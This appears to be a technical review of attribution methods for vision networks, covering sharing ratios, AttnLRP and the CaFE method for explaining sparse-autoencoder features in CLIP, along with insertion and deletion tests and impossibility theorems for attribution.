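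In 2024 the researchers called the result an instance-level ERF. Kim and colleagues later gave a more general definition of the instance-specific effective receptive field, for a feature *k* with activation $z_k$ on image *I*:

$$\mathrm{iERF}_k(I) = \{(p, A(p \mid z_k, I)) : p \in I\}.$$

Here $A(p \mid z_k, I)$ is the attribution of pixel or patch *p* to the feature's activation. This definition applies to a single number instead of a vector and works with any attribution method. Kim and colleagues use sharing ratios for convolutional networks and a version of LRP for transformers such as CLIP.

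### Why neurons that are off receive credit

Methods that start from a ReLU's output miss whatever kept a neuron inactive. *Switched linear projections for neural network interpretability* (2019) reports that 48 percent of VGG16's neurons were inactive on an average ImageNet image, and argues that something in the input must have turned them off. Han and colleagues include inactive neurons by computing the ratios before the ReLU.

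Their main argument for doing so is an experiment on the ImageNet validation set:

1. Run the network on a photograph and record which ReLUs are on and which position each max-pooling window selects.
2. Replace the photograph with an image of zeros.
3. Run the network again, but use the recorded choices in place of the ReLUs and max pooling.

ResNet-50 still chose the correct class out of 1,000 for 56.9 percent of the photographs, compared with 74.4 percent normally. In this version, a neuron recorded as on could take a negative value. When the researchers also set negative values to zero, accuracy rose to 73.3 percent. Random noise in place of the zeros gave an accuracy of 30.4 percent without this step and 73.7 percent with it.

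The second run has no image, but it has several million on/off values that the image determined, compared with only 150,528 numbers in the image itself. So the result shows that the on/off pattern retains most of the information the network needs to classify the image. The input is also all zeros, so every nonzero number the network computes comes from its constant offsets. The rule for dividing these offsets among the sources may therefore matter more than it seems.

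Earlier experiments also found that the on/off pattern carries a lot of information. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, froze its on/off patterns, and used them to control a second network whose weights they trained from scratch. The second network reached 79.7 percent accuracy, compared with 80.3 percent for an ordinary network. When the patterns came from an untrained network, accuracy was 67.1 percent. Jung, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *On-Off Pattern Encoding and Path-Count Encoding as Deep Neural Network Representations*, replaced one layer's activations at a time with rescaled on/off values. On CIFAR-10, this had little effect on accuracy at the last convolutional layer but lowered it at intermediate layers, where the exact values evidently matter more.

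None of this shows that the sharing ratio gives inactive neurons the right amount of credit. Suppose a vector is (3, −4) before the ReLU, with one source contributing (3, 0) and the other (0, −4). The second source gets a ratio of 0.64 for keeping the second channel off, which is reasonable because a change at that source could turn the channel on. If that source had contributed (0, −40) instead, its ratio would be 0.99, even though the next layer would still receive (3, 0) and the channel would be harder to turn on.

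Han and colleagues visually compared maps made with values from before and after the ReLU, and found the post-ReLU maps too sparse.

### Scores for class maps

The main quantitative tests evaluated class maps on ImageNet-S50, a set of 752 images with outlined objects. Han and colleagues make the map for a class by adding up the fields of all the vectors in the last convolutional layer, with weights derived from Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM is an older method that uses the activations and the average gradient of each channel to estimate how strongly each position supports a class. The researchers subtract the average score over all classes and set negative results to zero.

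The table gives some of the results for ResNet-50:

| Method | Map width | Pointing game | Localization | Fidelity | Stability (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing ratios, to the pixels | 224 | 0.953 | 0.576 | 0.082 | 0.104 |
| Sharing ratios, to a middle layer | 28 | 0.952 | 0.579 | 0.142 | 0.375 |
| Gradient | 224 | 0.654 | 0.370 | 0.063 | 0.172 |
| Guided backpropagation | 224 | 0.871 | 0.498 | 0.022 | 0.112 |
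| Integrated gradients | 224 | 0.759 | 0.382 | −0.016 | 0.171 |
| LRP, positive contributions only | 224 | 0.543 | 0.332 | 0.012 | 0.105 |
| Grad-CAM | 7 | 0.946 | 0.424 | 0.128 | 0.757 |

The pointing game counts how often the highest-scoring point lies on the object, with a margin of 15 pixels. Localization is the share of positive attribution that falls inside the object's outline. Sharing ratios do well on both, but guided backpropagation also scores high on localization even though its pictures barely depend on the chosen unit. Part of the sharing ratios' advantage comes from the final weighting. When Kim and colleagues used the Grad-CAM scores without the subtraction and clamping, localization fell from 0.576 to 0.507.

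Fidelity comes closest to a causal test. It measures the correlation between the drop in the class score when 200 random pixels are set to zero and the summed attributions of those pixels. The best value in the table, 0.142, means the map accounts for about 2 percent of the variation in the drops. Continuing the recursion from the middle layer down to the pixels reduces the correlation to 0.082. Coarse maps generally did better on this test, so the extra layers may not be the only reason for the decrease.

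Stability measures how much random noise added to the image changes the map, relative to how much it changes the image. On this metric, the pixel-level sharing ratios are practically tied with LRP.

These scores don't directly test the field of any one hidden vector. A class map can point to a dog even if the fields of individual vectors are wrong, as long as the errors cancel when the fields are added up. Han and colleagues offer examples for individual vectors. One vector's field covered a fluffy bird's head, and the most similar vectors from other images had fields showing similar things. The vectors that contributed to the bird-head vector had fields that the researchers labelled "bird head", "beak" and "small animal head".

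### Trying to manipulate the map

Changing an image too slightly for a person to notice can sometimes change its attribution map completely. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains why gradient maps are vulnerable to this. A ReLU network's output is piecewise linear, so the gradient is constant within each piece. A small change to the image can move it into another piece, where the output is almost the same but the gradient can be very different.

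Han and colleagues tested this on VGG16 with 100 pairs of ImageNet images. For each pair, they adjusted the first image $x$ to make its map resemble that of the second, $x_{\text{target}}$, while keeping the network's output *F* nearly unchanged. The adjusted image $x'$ minimised

$$\lambda_1\lVert\phi(x') - \phi(x_{\text{target}})\rVert^2 + \lambda_2\lVert F(x') - F(x)\rVert^2,$$

where φ is the attribution map. They allowed each colour value to change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. They also set all the class weights to 1, so that the outcome would not depend on Grad-CAM.

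The sharing-ratio maps stayed closer to the originals than the maps from the gradient, gradient times input, guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and LRP. In one example, only the sharing-ratio map still showed a goldfish. This test leaves out the class weights, so it measures the fields more directly than the ImageNet-S50 scores do, although it still adds them all together. But a map can be robust without being correct, since the output of an edge detector would also be hard to manipulate with such small changes.

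### Inserting and deleting concepts between layers

Kim and colleagues also studied how concepts in one layer of ResNet-50 contribute to concepts in a later one. They sampled one feature vector from each of 50,000 images, favoring vectors that contributed strongly to the output, and repeatedly split the collection into clusters. They used the average of each cluster as a concept vector, then approximated the feature vectors in each layer as combinations of a few concept vectors.

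Two tests measured how well an attribution method ranked the concepts in the earlier layer by their contributions to a chosen concept in the later layer. The deletion test set the coefficients of the earlier concepts to zero one after another, starting with the highest-ranked. The insertion test started with none of these concepts and added them in the same order. After each step, both tests ran the part of the network between the two layers and recorded the highest cosine similarity, a measure of agreement in direction, between the later concept and any vector in the later layer.

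On 100 images and five pairs of layers, integrated gradients gave a steeper fall under deletion and a faster rise under insertion than gradient times input, LRP, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, and SHAP, which approximates Shapley values. *Decompose the Model* ran an earlier version of this test on only 20 images and compared integrated gradients only with a random order. In both versions, the insertion curve sometimes rose above its original level because concepts that inhibited the later concept had not yet been added.

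This test intervenes on the network, so it gives better evidence about causes than the localization scores do. It doesn't validate the sharing ratio, which is not among the methods Kim and colleagues list. The sharing ratio divides credit among positions, whereas this test ranks concepts. The test also starts in a hidden layer, so it can't show whether a concept's field contains the right pixels.

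The result also depends on the approximation. In the eight layers for which Kim and colleagues give figures, the part left out was 37 to 69 percent as long as the original vector. At 69 percent, the approximation loses nearly half the vector's squared length. Deleting a concept meant setting its coefficient to zero, the same baseline that integrated gradients used. Setting the coefficient to a different value could change the ranking, as Picard and colleagues found for pixels.

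### When a pixel changes

A field made from sharing ratios describes one run of the network, with its ReLUs as they were on that image. Lakshminarayanan and Singh's formula for the output of a ReLU network without offsets shows what this leaves out:

$$\hat y(x) = \sum_p x(p)\,A(x,p)\,w(p).$$

The sum runs over all paths *p*. The pixel at the start of the path is $x(p)$, the product of the weights along it is $w(p)$, and $A(x,p)$ is 1 if every ReLU on the path is on and 0 otherwise. Changing a pixel changes $x(p)$, but it can also turn ReLUs on or off, changing which paths count. The sharing ratios give credit for the pattern that occurred and don't calculate when it would switch. If the on/off pattern contains most of the information, as the experiment with blank images suggests, this omission is serious.

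Attribution scores can add up correctly and still fail to predict how a model behaves near a given input. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves this for methods that are complete (the scores add up to the change in output from a baseline) and linear (the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores). Such methods are often less reliable for predicting this behavior than the plain gradient. The theorem does not cover sharing ratios, because dividing by $\lVert v\rVert^2$ makes them nonlinear, but summing to 1 does not guarantee accurate predictions either. Kim and colleagues say they are not claiming "formal causal identification".

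The recursion can credit the wrong pixels even if no ReLU switches. Suppose a vector *s* = (3, 4) gets its first entry from pixel A and its second from pixel B, so its field gives 0.36 to A and 0.64 to B. The next layer uses only the first channel of *s* and produces *v* = (3, 3). Since *s* is the only source of *v*, its sharing ratio is 1, and *v* has the same field as *s*. Pixel B therefore gets 64 percent of the credit for *v*, although changing B would have no effect on *v*. LRP keeps a separate score for each channel, so it would give all the credit to A.

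## CLIP: tracing sparse-autoencoder features through attention

Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE) explains one sparse-autoencoder feature at a time in vision transformers. Han and colleagues, who also developed sharing ratios, introduced it in 2025 and tested it on CLIP, a model that learns to match images with their captions. CaFE computes an instance-specific effective receptive field (ERF) for the feature's activation at one token, with one score per image patch.

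### Naming a feature by where it fires

Researchers usually work out what an SAE feature represents by collecting the images that activate it most and marking the patches where it fires. *D-Scope* (2026), a study of image-generating transformers, still does this. For each feature, it finds the token with the highest activation in each image, cuts out the patch at that token's location, and treats 64 such patches as the feature's "visual evidence".

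This works well for many features. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) labelled about 6,600 SAE features by hand, from all layers of three vision transformers, including CLIP. Features were significantly easier to interpret when the labellers could see the most active patch as well as the whole image. In early layers, most features detect patterns within a single patch. One fires on L-shaped corners, but only if the corner lines up with the patch grid rather than straddling several patches. A feature in a later layer fires on the foreheads of many kinds of animal. It fires in the right place, but it probably responds to a patch of fur there only because of the face around it.

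By CLIP's later layers, every token has received information from the whole image many times. Training also does little to keep information about an object at that object's position, because it compares only one summary vector per image with the caption. Han and colleagues found features whose most active tokens were scattered over unrelated parts of the image. One of these, which they call "Despair", fired most strongly on a patch of background floor, and no one could guess the label from that patch alone.

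### From one activation to a map

CaFE produces a map for one feature on one image as follows:

1. Run the image through CLIP up to the chosen layer and apply that layer's SAE to every token.
2. Choose a feature *k* and find the token where its activation $z_k$ is highest.
3. Give the feature at that token a relevance equal to $z_k$, and give everything else in the layer a relevance of zero.
4. Pass the relevance back through the SAE encoder to the token's vector. The encoder is a linear layer followed by a ReLU, so the basic LRP rule can handle it.
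5. Pass the relevance back through the transformer's layers with AttnLRP, a version of LRP for attention, until it reaches the patches.
6. Combine each patch's scores, one per channel, into a single score.

Han and colleagues also tried replacing LRP in steps 3 to 5 with the gradient, integrated gradients, or KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling.

In step 6, Kim and colleagues combine a patch's channel scores $r_c$ by taking the length of the vector they form, $\sqrt{\sum_c r_c^2}$, which can't be negative. A patch with scores of (3, −4) lowered the activation on balance, since its scores add up to −1, but it gets a combined score of 5, the same as a patch with scores of (3, 4). The map therefore shows how strongly each patch was involved, but not whether it raised or lowered the activation. The combined scores also no longer add up to $z_k$.

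In the 2026 extension, Kim and colleagues kept the procedure but renamed it Concept-Anchored Feature Explanation. They also described the highlighted patches as "attributional" evidence, whereas the 2025 paper called them causal.

### The AttnLRP rules

*XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention heads and LayerNorm as the main reasons plain gradients work badly in transformers. LayerNorm subtracts the mean from a token's vector and divides the result by its standard deviation. Doubling every entry of the vector also doubles the standard deviation, so the output hardly changes. Gradient times input, summed over the entries, estimates the effect of scaling the whole vector, so it is close to zero however important the vector is.

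Deep networks have a second problem, called gradient shattering, in which gradients can change erratically between similar inputs. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) reports much more of this noise in vision transformers than in language models.

Their method treats each operation in the network separately. Near the actual input *x*, it replaces the operation with a linear approximation,

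$$f(x) = \sum_i J_i x_i + \tilde b, \qquad R_i = \frac{J_i x_i}{f(x)}\,R,$$

where $J_i$ is the derivative with respect to input *i*, *R* is the relevance that arrives from above, and $\tilde b$ is whatever the linear part leaves over. The leftover part can absorb relevance that no input receives. For a linear layer, this gives the basic LRP rule. A nonlinear function with a single input, such as ReLU, passes all its relevance to that input. The other three operations need more care.

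**Normalisation.** Applying the formula directly to LayerNorm would assign over 99 percent of the relevance to the leftover part, for the same reason that gradient times input fails. AttnLRP instead treats the standard deviation as a constant and passes each entry's relevance through unchanged. This simplification ignores any effect a patch might have on a feature by changing the standard deviation.

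**Attention weights times values.** A token receives the output $O = \sum_i s_i v_i$, where $s_i$ is the attention weight on token *i* and $v_i$ is one entry of that token's value vector. AttnLRP first divides the relevance among the terms of the sum in proportion to their size. It then gives half of each term's share to the weight and half to the value:

$$R(s_i) = R(v_i) = \frac{s_i v_i}{2\,O}\,R .$$

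A product is zero if either factor is zero, like the AND unit in the first section, and Shapley values also give each factor half. For a full value vector, a weight's relevance is the sum of its shares from all the entries. Without the 2 in the denominator, the total relevance would double at every such product.

**Softmax.** The softmax function turns the matches $x_i$ between a query and the keys into the weights $s_i$. AttnLRP's rule is

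$$R(x_i) = x_i\Big(R(s_i) - s_i\sum_j R(s_j)\Big).$$

A positive match gains relevance only if its weight received more than a proportional share of it. The remaining relevance is assigned to the part of the softmax output that doesn't depend on the input. Achtibat and colleagues justify including this part by noting that softmax still produces equal weights when all the matches are zero.

### One attention step with two tokens

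Suppose an image has only two tokens, one for a patch of sky and one for a dog's face, and a feature fires at the sky token. To keep the numbers small, let every query, key and value be a single number. The sky token's query is 1, and the two keys are 0 and 1.10, so the matches are also 0 and 1.10. Softmax turns these into weights of 0.25 and 0.75. With values of 2 and 6, the sky token receives 0.5 + 4.5 = 5. We take this output as the feature's activation and trace a relevance of 5 backwards:

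| | Sky token | Face token |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the sky token's query | 0 | 1.10 |
| Attention weight | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Value | 2 | 6 |
| Contribution to the output | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Relevance of the value | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| Relevance of the attention weight | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| Relevance of the match, after softmax | 0 | 0.41 |

The two attention weights have a total relevance of 2.5. Softmax passes on 1.10 × (2.25 − 0.75 × 2.5) = 0.41 of it, and the leftover part absorbs about 2.1. The match of 1.10 is a product of the sky token's query and the face token's key, so each token gets half of the 0.41. In total, the face token gets 2.46 and the sky token gets 0.46, so AttnLRP gives most of the relevance to the face, whereas an activation map would mark the sky.

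*XAI for Transformers* had proposed a simpler rule, CP-LRP, which treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the values. It would give the face token 4.5 and the sky token 0.5. We can compare both rules' scores with the effect of removing each token. Setting the face token's key and value to zero makes the weights equal and lowers the output from 5 to 1, a drop of 4. Setting the sky token's query, key and value to zero lowers the output to 3, a drop of 2. Both rules rank the tokens correctly, but they understate the sky token's role relative to the face's, because the sky token's query directed the attention to the face.

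A real transformer also has a residual connection around each attention step. LRP splits the relevance between the attention output and the token's previous vector in proportion to their contributions, so some relevance can stay at the firing token through many layers. If most of it stays there, the relevance map will be similar to the activation map.

### What makes AttnLRP work on images

Achtibat and colleagues compared attribution methods on the class scores of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, using 3,200 ImageNet images. They removed the parts of each image in order of relevance, once starting with the least relevant and once with the most relevant, and measured the area between the two curves of the class score. A larger area means a better ranking:

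| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Random order | 0.01 |
| Gradient times input | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 |
| CP-LRP | 2.53 |
| CP-LRP with the γ-rule | 6.06 |
| AttnLRP with the γ-rule | 6.19 |

The γ-rule accounts for most of the improvement. It changes how linear layers divide relevance by giving extra weight to contributions that agree with the unit's sign. If $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of unit *i* to a unit *j* with a positive total, and $z_{ij}^+$ is the same number with negative values set to zero, the rule is

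$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij} + \gamma z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'}\big(z_{i'j} + \gamma z_{i'j}^+\big)}\,R_j .$$

In the earlier example with contributions of 10 and −9.9, setting γ = 1 shrinks the shares from 100 and −99 to 1.98 and −0.98. This keeps large shares of opposite sign from dominating the map, but it also gives less weight to evidence against the feature. Achtibat and colleagues say that γ must be tuned to the model and dataset to get accurate results. Han and colleagues don't give the value they used for CLIP.

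With the γ-rule already applied, the special treatment of attention weights raised the score only from 6.06 to 6.19. Achtibat and colleagues recommend skipping the softmax for ordinary vision transformers when speed matters. The attention rules made more difference in Mixtral 8x7b, a language model that also uses softmax to route each token to specialised subnetworks. In that model, AttnLRP's highest-scoring word was part of the correct answer 96 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for CP-LRP.

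### Later criticisms and changes

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) showed that AttnLRP's scores depend on how a programmer groups a calculation. AttnLRP splits the score equally between the two inputs to each multiplication. If a program computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 by multiplying 2 by 3 first, the 4 gets a score of 12 and the 2 and 3 get 6 each. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, the 2 gets 12 and the 3 and 4 get 6 each. Setting any factor to zero lowers the result by 24 in both cases. The paper also compared two small attention networks without softmax that computed the same function but grouped the multiplications differently. Their AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79.

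They then compared LRP scores with the effect of removing single words from film reviews, using the language model BERT. On a set of short reviews, the correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On a set of longer reviews, it was 0.26 for CP-LRP and 0.25 for AttnLRP. Removing single words misses redundant evidence. When the researchers removed words cumulatively, AttnLRP did slightly better on the short reviews and CP-LRP on the long ones. Neither method is clearly better in these tests, and the two score almost the same on ViT-B/16, so the choice between them probably matters less for CLIP than the choice of γ.

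Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (*Revisiting LRP*, 2025) pointed out that AttnLRP ignores positional encodings, which represent each token's position in a transformer's input. Many vision transformers add a learned position vector $P_i$ to each patch's vector $E_i$ before the first layer. Bakish and colleagues divide the relevance between the two in proportion to their values. If a channel has $P_i = 1$ and $E_i = 3$, the position gets a quarter of the relevance. When they masked the least relevant patches first in DeiT, accuracy stayed higher with their method than with AttnLRP at all three model sizes they tried. When they masked the most relevant patches first, their method did worse than AttnLRP in half of the comparisons.

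Position matters more for some SAE features than for class scores. The *residual replacement model* study found features that fire on particular rows, columns or patches. For such a feature, a map of the image content could highlight whatever was at that position, even though the position drove the activation.

Gradients can also be corrected. LibraGrad does this by pruning and rescaling some of the paths that gradients take backwards through the network, and *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* extended it to SAE features. The researchers used the gradients to pick a small set of features and measured how much of the class score that set could reproduce. For CLIP, the correction raised this share from 52 to 82 percent. Gradient noise is therefore a serious problem for SAE features in CLIP, but it may not be a reason to abandon gradients, since CaFE's comparison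 includes only uncorrected ones.

*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) runs LRP on the record of operations that deep-learning software already keeps for computing gradients, so researchers don't have to rewrite the method for each new architecture.

### Testing the maps on CLIP

Han and colleagues used ViT-L/14, a version of CLIP's image network that has 24 layers and divides images into patches 14 pixels wide. An image 224 pixels wide gives 256 patches, plus the class token. For each layer, they trained a separate Matryoshka SAE on 500 million patches from the ImageNet training images. A Matryoshka SAE contains nested dictionaries of increasing size, and each is trained to reconstruct the activations using only its own features.

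They tested the maps by insertion, adding patches to a blank image in order of score and recording how quickly the feature's activation recovered. As a baseline, they ranked patches by how strongly the feature fired on them, as researchers do when they name a feature from its activation map.

Attribution beat this baseline across the layers. AttnLRP did best among the four attribution methods, and Kim and colleagues also report that integrated gradients came close behind. Both papers plot the results as curves without listing the values, so the order of the methods is clearer than the size of the differences. Attribution gave a modest improvement even for features that fire on their own evidence. The test measures whether the chosen patches are sufficient to restore the activation, which is only part of what a causal claim requires.

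Integrated gradients came surprisingly close to AttnLRP, given that it was far behind on the class scores of ViT-B/16. One possible reason is that the CLIP tests cover features from many layers, while a class score always depends on the whole network. Gradients for a feature in an early layer pass through few layers, so they have less chance to become noisy.

### How common non-local features are

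A non-local feature activates most strongly away from the evidence that produces it. To estimate how common these features are, Han and colleagues looked at the first 100 features in each layer and flagged those whose most active patches didn't match their attribution maps. They found few before layer 9, and all of those fired only on the class token. The number rose sharply in the higher layers and peaked at layer 22, where about 14 percent of the features were non-local.

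So even at layer 22, about six features in seven fired roughly where their evidence was. An activation map is usually a reasonable first guess, but activation maps alone don't show which features are the exceptions.

The rise with depth is plausible because attention has had more opportunities to move information by the later layers. The *residual replacement model* study also found that features depend on wider context with depth, and that position detectors become more diffuse. The early cases are a little different because the class token has no position in the image. Any feature that fires only there counts as non-local, even if attention hasn't moved anything between patches.

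The figure of 14 percent is much less certain than the trend. Even with a random sample of 100 features, the true share could plausibly be from about 9 to 22 percent, and the first 100 features of a Matryoshka SAE probably aren't a random sample. They belong to the smallest dictionaries, which have to reconstruct the activations with few features and so tend to learn broad concepts. If broad concepts are more often non-local, the share in the full dictionary would be lower.

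The count also assumes that the attribution maps are right. If AttnLRP produces a bad map for a feature that fires on local evidence, the feature looks non-local. All layers used the same SAE settings, so some differences between layers could come from how well each SAE fits. By contrast, the *residual replacement model* study tried a range of settings and kept only SAEs that left less than 15 percent of the variance unexplained.

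### "Despair", "Three" and knight armour

The map for "Despair" highlights spilled pills, although the feature fires most strongly on the floor. Han and colleagues report that it fires only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face. They also describe a "roaring face" feature that needs eyes and a nose as well as an open mouth. A map can suggest such combinations but can't confirm them, because the AND and OR units in the first section can receive identical scores. Covering the pills and the face separately would show whether the feature needs both.

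Feature 14 in layer 22 fires at seemingly arbitrary positions, but in Kim and colleagues' examples its maps highlight three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third. They conclude that the feature represents the number three. The digit is the most persuasive example, because it looks nothing like a group of objects. CLIP could plausibly learn such a feature from captions, which use the same word for the digit and for the size of the group. But a detector of small groups would produce the same maps for the first two images. A simple way to distinguish the two would be to test the feature on pictures of two or four similar objects.

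The most active patches for feature 69 in layer 20 come from scenes with armoured knights, so the feature could respond to the armour or to something else that such scenes share. Kim and colleagues interpret it as an armour detector because the maps concentrate on the metal texture and structure of the armour. The maps here help to choose between two reasonable labels, whereas the activation map for "Three" didn't suggest any label.

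### Features on the class token

CLIP's class token starts as the same learned vector for every image and collects information from the patches through attention. If a feature fires on this token, we can list the images that activate it most, but there is no corresponding patch to cut out. *D-Scope*'s method and others that need a location for every token therefore don't work on the class token.

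CaFE handles the class token like any other token. Kim and colleagues give the example of a feature they call "Green Image", whose maps highlight green regions throughout the scene. From the top images alone, the feature might have seemed to respond to forests or lawns. The maps make colour a more likely explanation, but they don't prove it, because a green leaf also has a texture and a shape that the feature could be responding to.

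*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) tries to find out which aspect of a region matters. It uses gradients to trace a class-token feature back to SAE features on the patches. To interpret a patch feature, it changes the patch vectors along the feature's direction and uses a separate network to reconstruct an image from them. If strengthening the feature made the reconstructed leaves greener without changing their shape, that would be evidence that the feature encodes colour. An attribution map can't provide this evidence because it shows only which regions matter.

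### The researchers' own caveats

Han and colleagues first mention the amount of computation required. Each map needs a forward and a backward pass, and their dictionaries are large. One feature they discuss is number 10,303. Mapping 10,000 features in each of 24 layers, with ten images per feature, would take 2.4 million maps. Each map still takes far less computation than one from KernelSHAP, for which Achtibat and colleagues used 2,000 samples per map.

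They also acknowledge that judging by eye whether a feature is non-local is subjective, and they leave an automatic criterion to future work. One such criterion could be the distance between the most active patch and the centre of the attribution map, although a feature like "Green Image" has no meaningful centre. They studied only vision transformers, but they expect similar mixing of context in language models and suggest extending CaFE to text.

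## Whether the CLIP tests show causes

Han and colleagues reason that if their maps find the patches that cause a feature to fire, inserting only those patches into a blank image should restore the activation. The patches restored it faster than patches ranked by activation did. But a ranking can pass this test and still miss part of what the feature depends on in the photograph, so passing it doesn't prove that the maps found the causes.

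### What an insertion curve measures

Let $x$ be a photograph divided into $n$ patches, and let $x^{(m)}$ be a blank image with the $m$ highest-scoring patches pasted in. The insertion curve plots the feature's activation $z_k(x^{(m)})$ against $m$. The usual summary is the area under the curve, which we can write as a share of the original activation:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n}\frac{z_k(x^{(m)})}{z_k(x)} .$$

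Pasting patches into a blank image is an intervention on the input, so a rising curve shows that the patches together cause the feature to activate on that image. The curve doesn't show which patches were needed, because it follows only one order of insertion. It also doesn't show what removing them from the photograph would do.

Four invented units illustrate the difference. The photograph contains spilled pills, a frowning face and a floor, but no doctor. We insert the three parts into a blank image in that order, then delete them from the photograph in the same order, and record the activation after each step:

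| The unit fires on | Inserting pills, face, floor | Deleting pills, face, floor |
|---|---|---|
| Pills | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Pills and a face together | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Pills or a face | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Pills, unless a doctor is present | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

Three of the units have the same insertion curve. Deletion picks out the unit that responds to either pills or a face, but it can't distinguish a unit that needs only pills from one that needs both. Neither test shows the effect of the doctor, because the photograph contains no doctor to insert or delete.

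The blank canvas is also a problem because the sparse autoencoder learned its features from ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the image is still 90 percent blank after 25 of CLIP's 256 patches are inserted. Picard and colleagues compared insertion scores for class predictions across 11 fills and 14,000 explanations. The ranking of attribution methods depended much less on the fill than it did under deletion, but that may not make the scores more trustworthy. Picard and colleagues think the starting image is so strange that a method does well if it brings the network back to familiar-looking images in a few steps.

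For a non-local feature, the attribution map tends to pick out a whole object, while the patches with the highest activations may be scattered over the background. This could have helped attribution in the CLIP comparison, because inserting any recognizable object might reactivate more features than inserting patches of floor. Han and colleagues compared their maps only with the activation ranking, so adding random patches and patches from an unrelated object would be a useful control.

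*Learn to Rank* (2026) trains an attribution method to optimise insertion and deletion scores. Such a method may find influential pixels, but those scores are no longer independent evidence that it does.

### The missing deletion result

The abstract of the 2025 paper states that CaFE "recovers or suppresses feature activations" more effectively than activation-ranked patches, but the paper's experiments cover only recovery. On their workshop poster, Han and colleagues also describe a deletion test, but explain that they left out the result because removing the patches at the selected location immediately set the feature to zero, so every method got the same deletion score. Deleting patches did suppress the features, but the test gave no evidence that CaFE chose better patches to delete.

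One interpretation is that the feature needs the patch where it fires. The floor would then be part of what causes "Despair" to activate at the floor token, even though the map highlights the pills. This is plausible for a transformer. In the two-token example in the previous section, removing the sky token lowered the output from 5 to 3, although most of the evidence came from the face.

Alternatively, the test may be too blunt. Blanking a patch changes its token's vector at every layer, so the feature could switch off because the token has become abnormal, even if nothing about the floor mattered. If Han and colleagues instead removed the token altogether, its activation would disappear by definition. They don't say how they removed patches, or whether they checked if the feature had moved to another token.

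The tie between methods is odd. The activation ranking always deletes the firing patch first, but for a non-local feature, a good attribution map should rank that patch low. The two deletion curves should therefore differ until the attribution ranking also deletes it. The tie could mean that the attribution maps ranked the firing patch near the top too, which is likely for the many features that respond to the content of the patch where they fire. It could also mean that deleting almost any important patch switched the feature off, or that the procedure removed the firing patch under every method.

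A modified deletion test could separate these possibilities. Researchers could leave the firing patch in place and delete the others in order of attribution. They could also replace the firing patch with another piece of ordinary floor and record the feature's highest activation over all tokens. If the feature still fires with the new floor but stops firing when the pills are deleted, the original floor patch was only the location where it fired.

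Deletion results matter because they can disagree with insertion results. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) describes an earlier benchmark in which methods that did well on one test did poorly on the other.

### A weaker claim in 2026

Kim and colleagues replaced "Causal" with "Concept-Anchored" in the method's name and also weakened the claim about insertion. The 2025 paper presented insertion as a check on whether the method finds "true causal patches", but the new paper calls it a proxy for "attributional sufficiency". In the new paper's conclusion, they disclaim formal causal identification and describe the framework as a way to generate plausible explanations. They leave interventional probes, which would strengthen the link between attribution and cause, to future work.

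The 2026 paper also describes the results more cautiously, changing the 2025 wording that attribution "highly outperformed" the activation baseline across the layers to "generally outperforms". The new claims fit the experiment much better, since insertion tests sufficiency. But the paper still makes a causal claim when it describes the maps as disentangling which pixels "truly drive" a token's state.

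### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim, PNAS, January 2024) proves a more general limit on what attribution scores can establish. The limit applies to methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and Shapley values.

Someone sees only the scores and has to choose between two claims about the network, such as "brightening this pixel raises the activation" and "brightening this pixel lowers it". The theorem assumes that the possible networks include piecewise linear functions, which ReLU networks can represent. It also assumes that the baseline lies outside the range of inputs that the claims are about. Under these conditions, every rule for choosing between the claims satisfies

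$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1 .$$

Sensitivity is the probability of accepting the first claim when it is true, and specificity is the probability of rejecting it when the second claim is true. Each is taken for the network that makes it lowest. Deciding by coin toss, without using the scores, also gives a sensitivity and specificity that add up to 1.

Two units with a single input show why. The input is $x = 1$ and the baseline is 0:

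$$z_A(x) = x, \qquad z_B(x) = 4x - 6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12) .$$

Both units go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input, so by completeness both get a score of 1. But unit B rises to 2 halfway along and then falls back to 1. Raising the input from 1 to 1.1 raises unit A to 1.1 and lowers unit B to 0.8. You can't tell from the score which of these will happen, because it depends only on the two endpoints.

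Smooth functions can behave the same way. For $z(x) = ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, again with a baseline of 0, the score is $a - 1$ and the slope is $an - 1$. With $a = ½$ and $n = 10$, the score is −0.5 and the slope is 4, so the input has a negative score even though increasing it increases the activation.

For networks with more inputs, we can add up one such function per input. Integrated gradients and Shapley values score each input by the change in its own function, so almost any set of scores is compatible with almost any behaviour near the actual image. This is a worst-case result, so an attribution map for a trained network may still be a good guide to its behaviour, but completeness and linearity don't guarantee this.

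The theorem does not apply to some questions. In the one-input example, the score correctly gives the effect of replacing the input with the baseline. In a linear model, dividing an input's score by the input's difference from the baseline gives the slope everywhere. A gradient, by definition, describes the effect of sufficiently small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question concretely and then running the model repeatedly on altered inputs, which can outperform more complex attribution methods.

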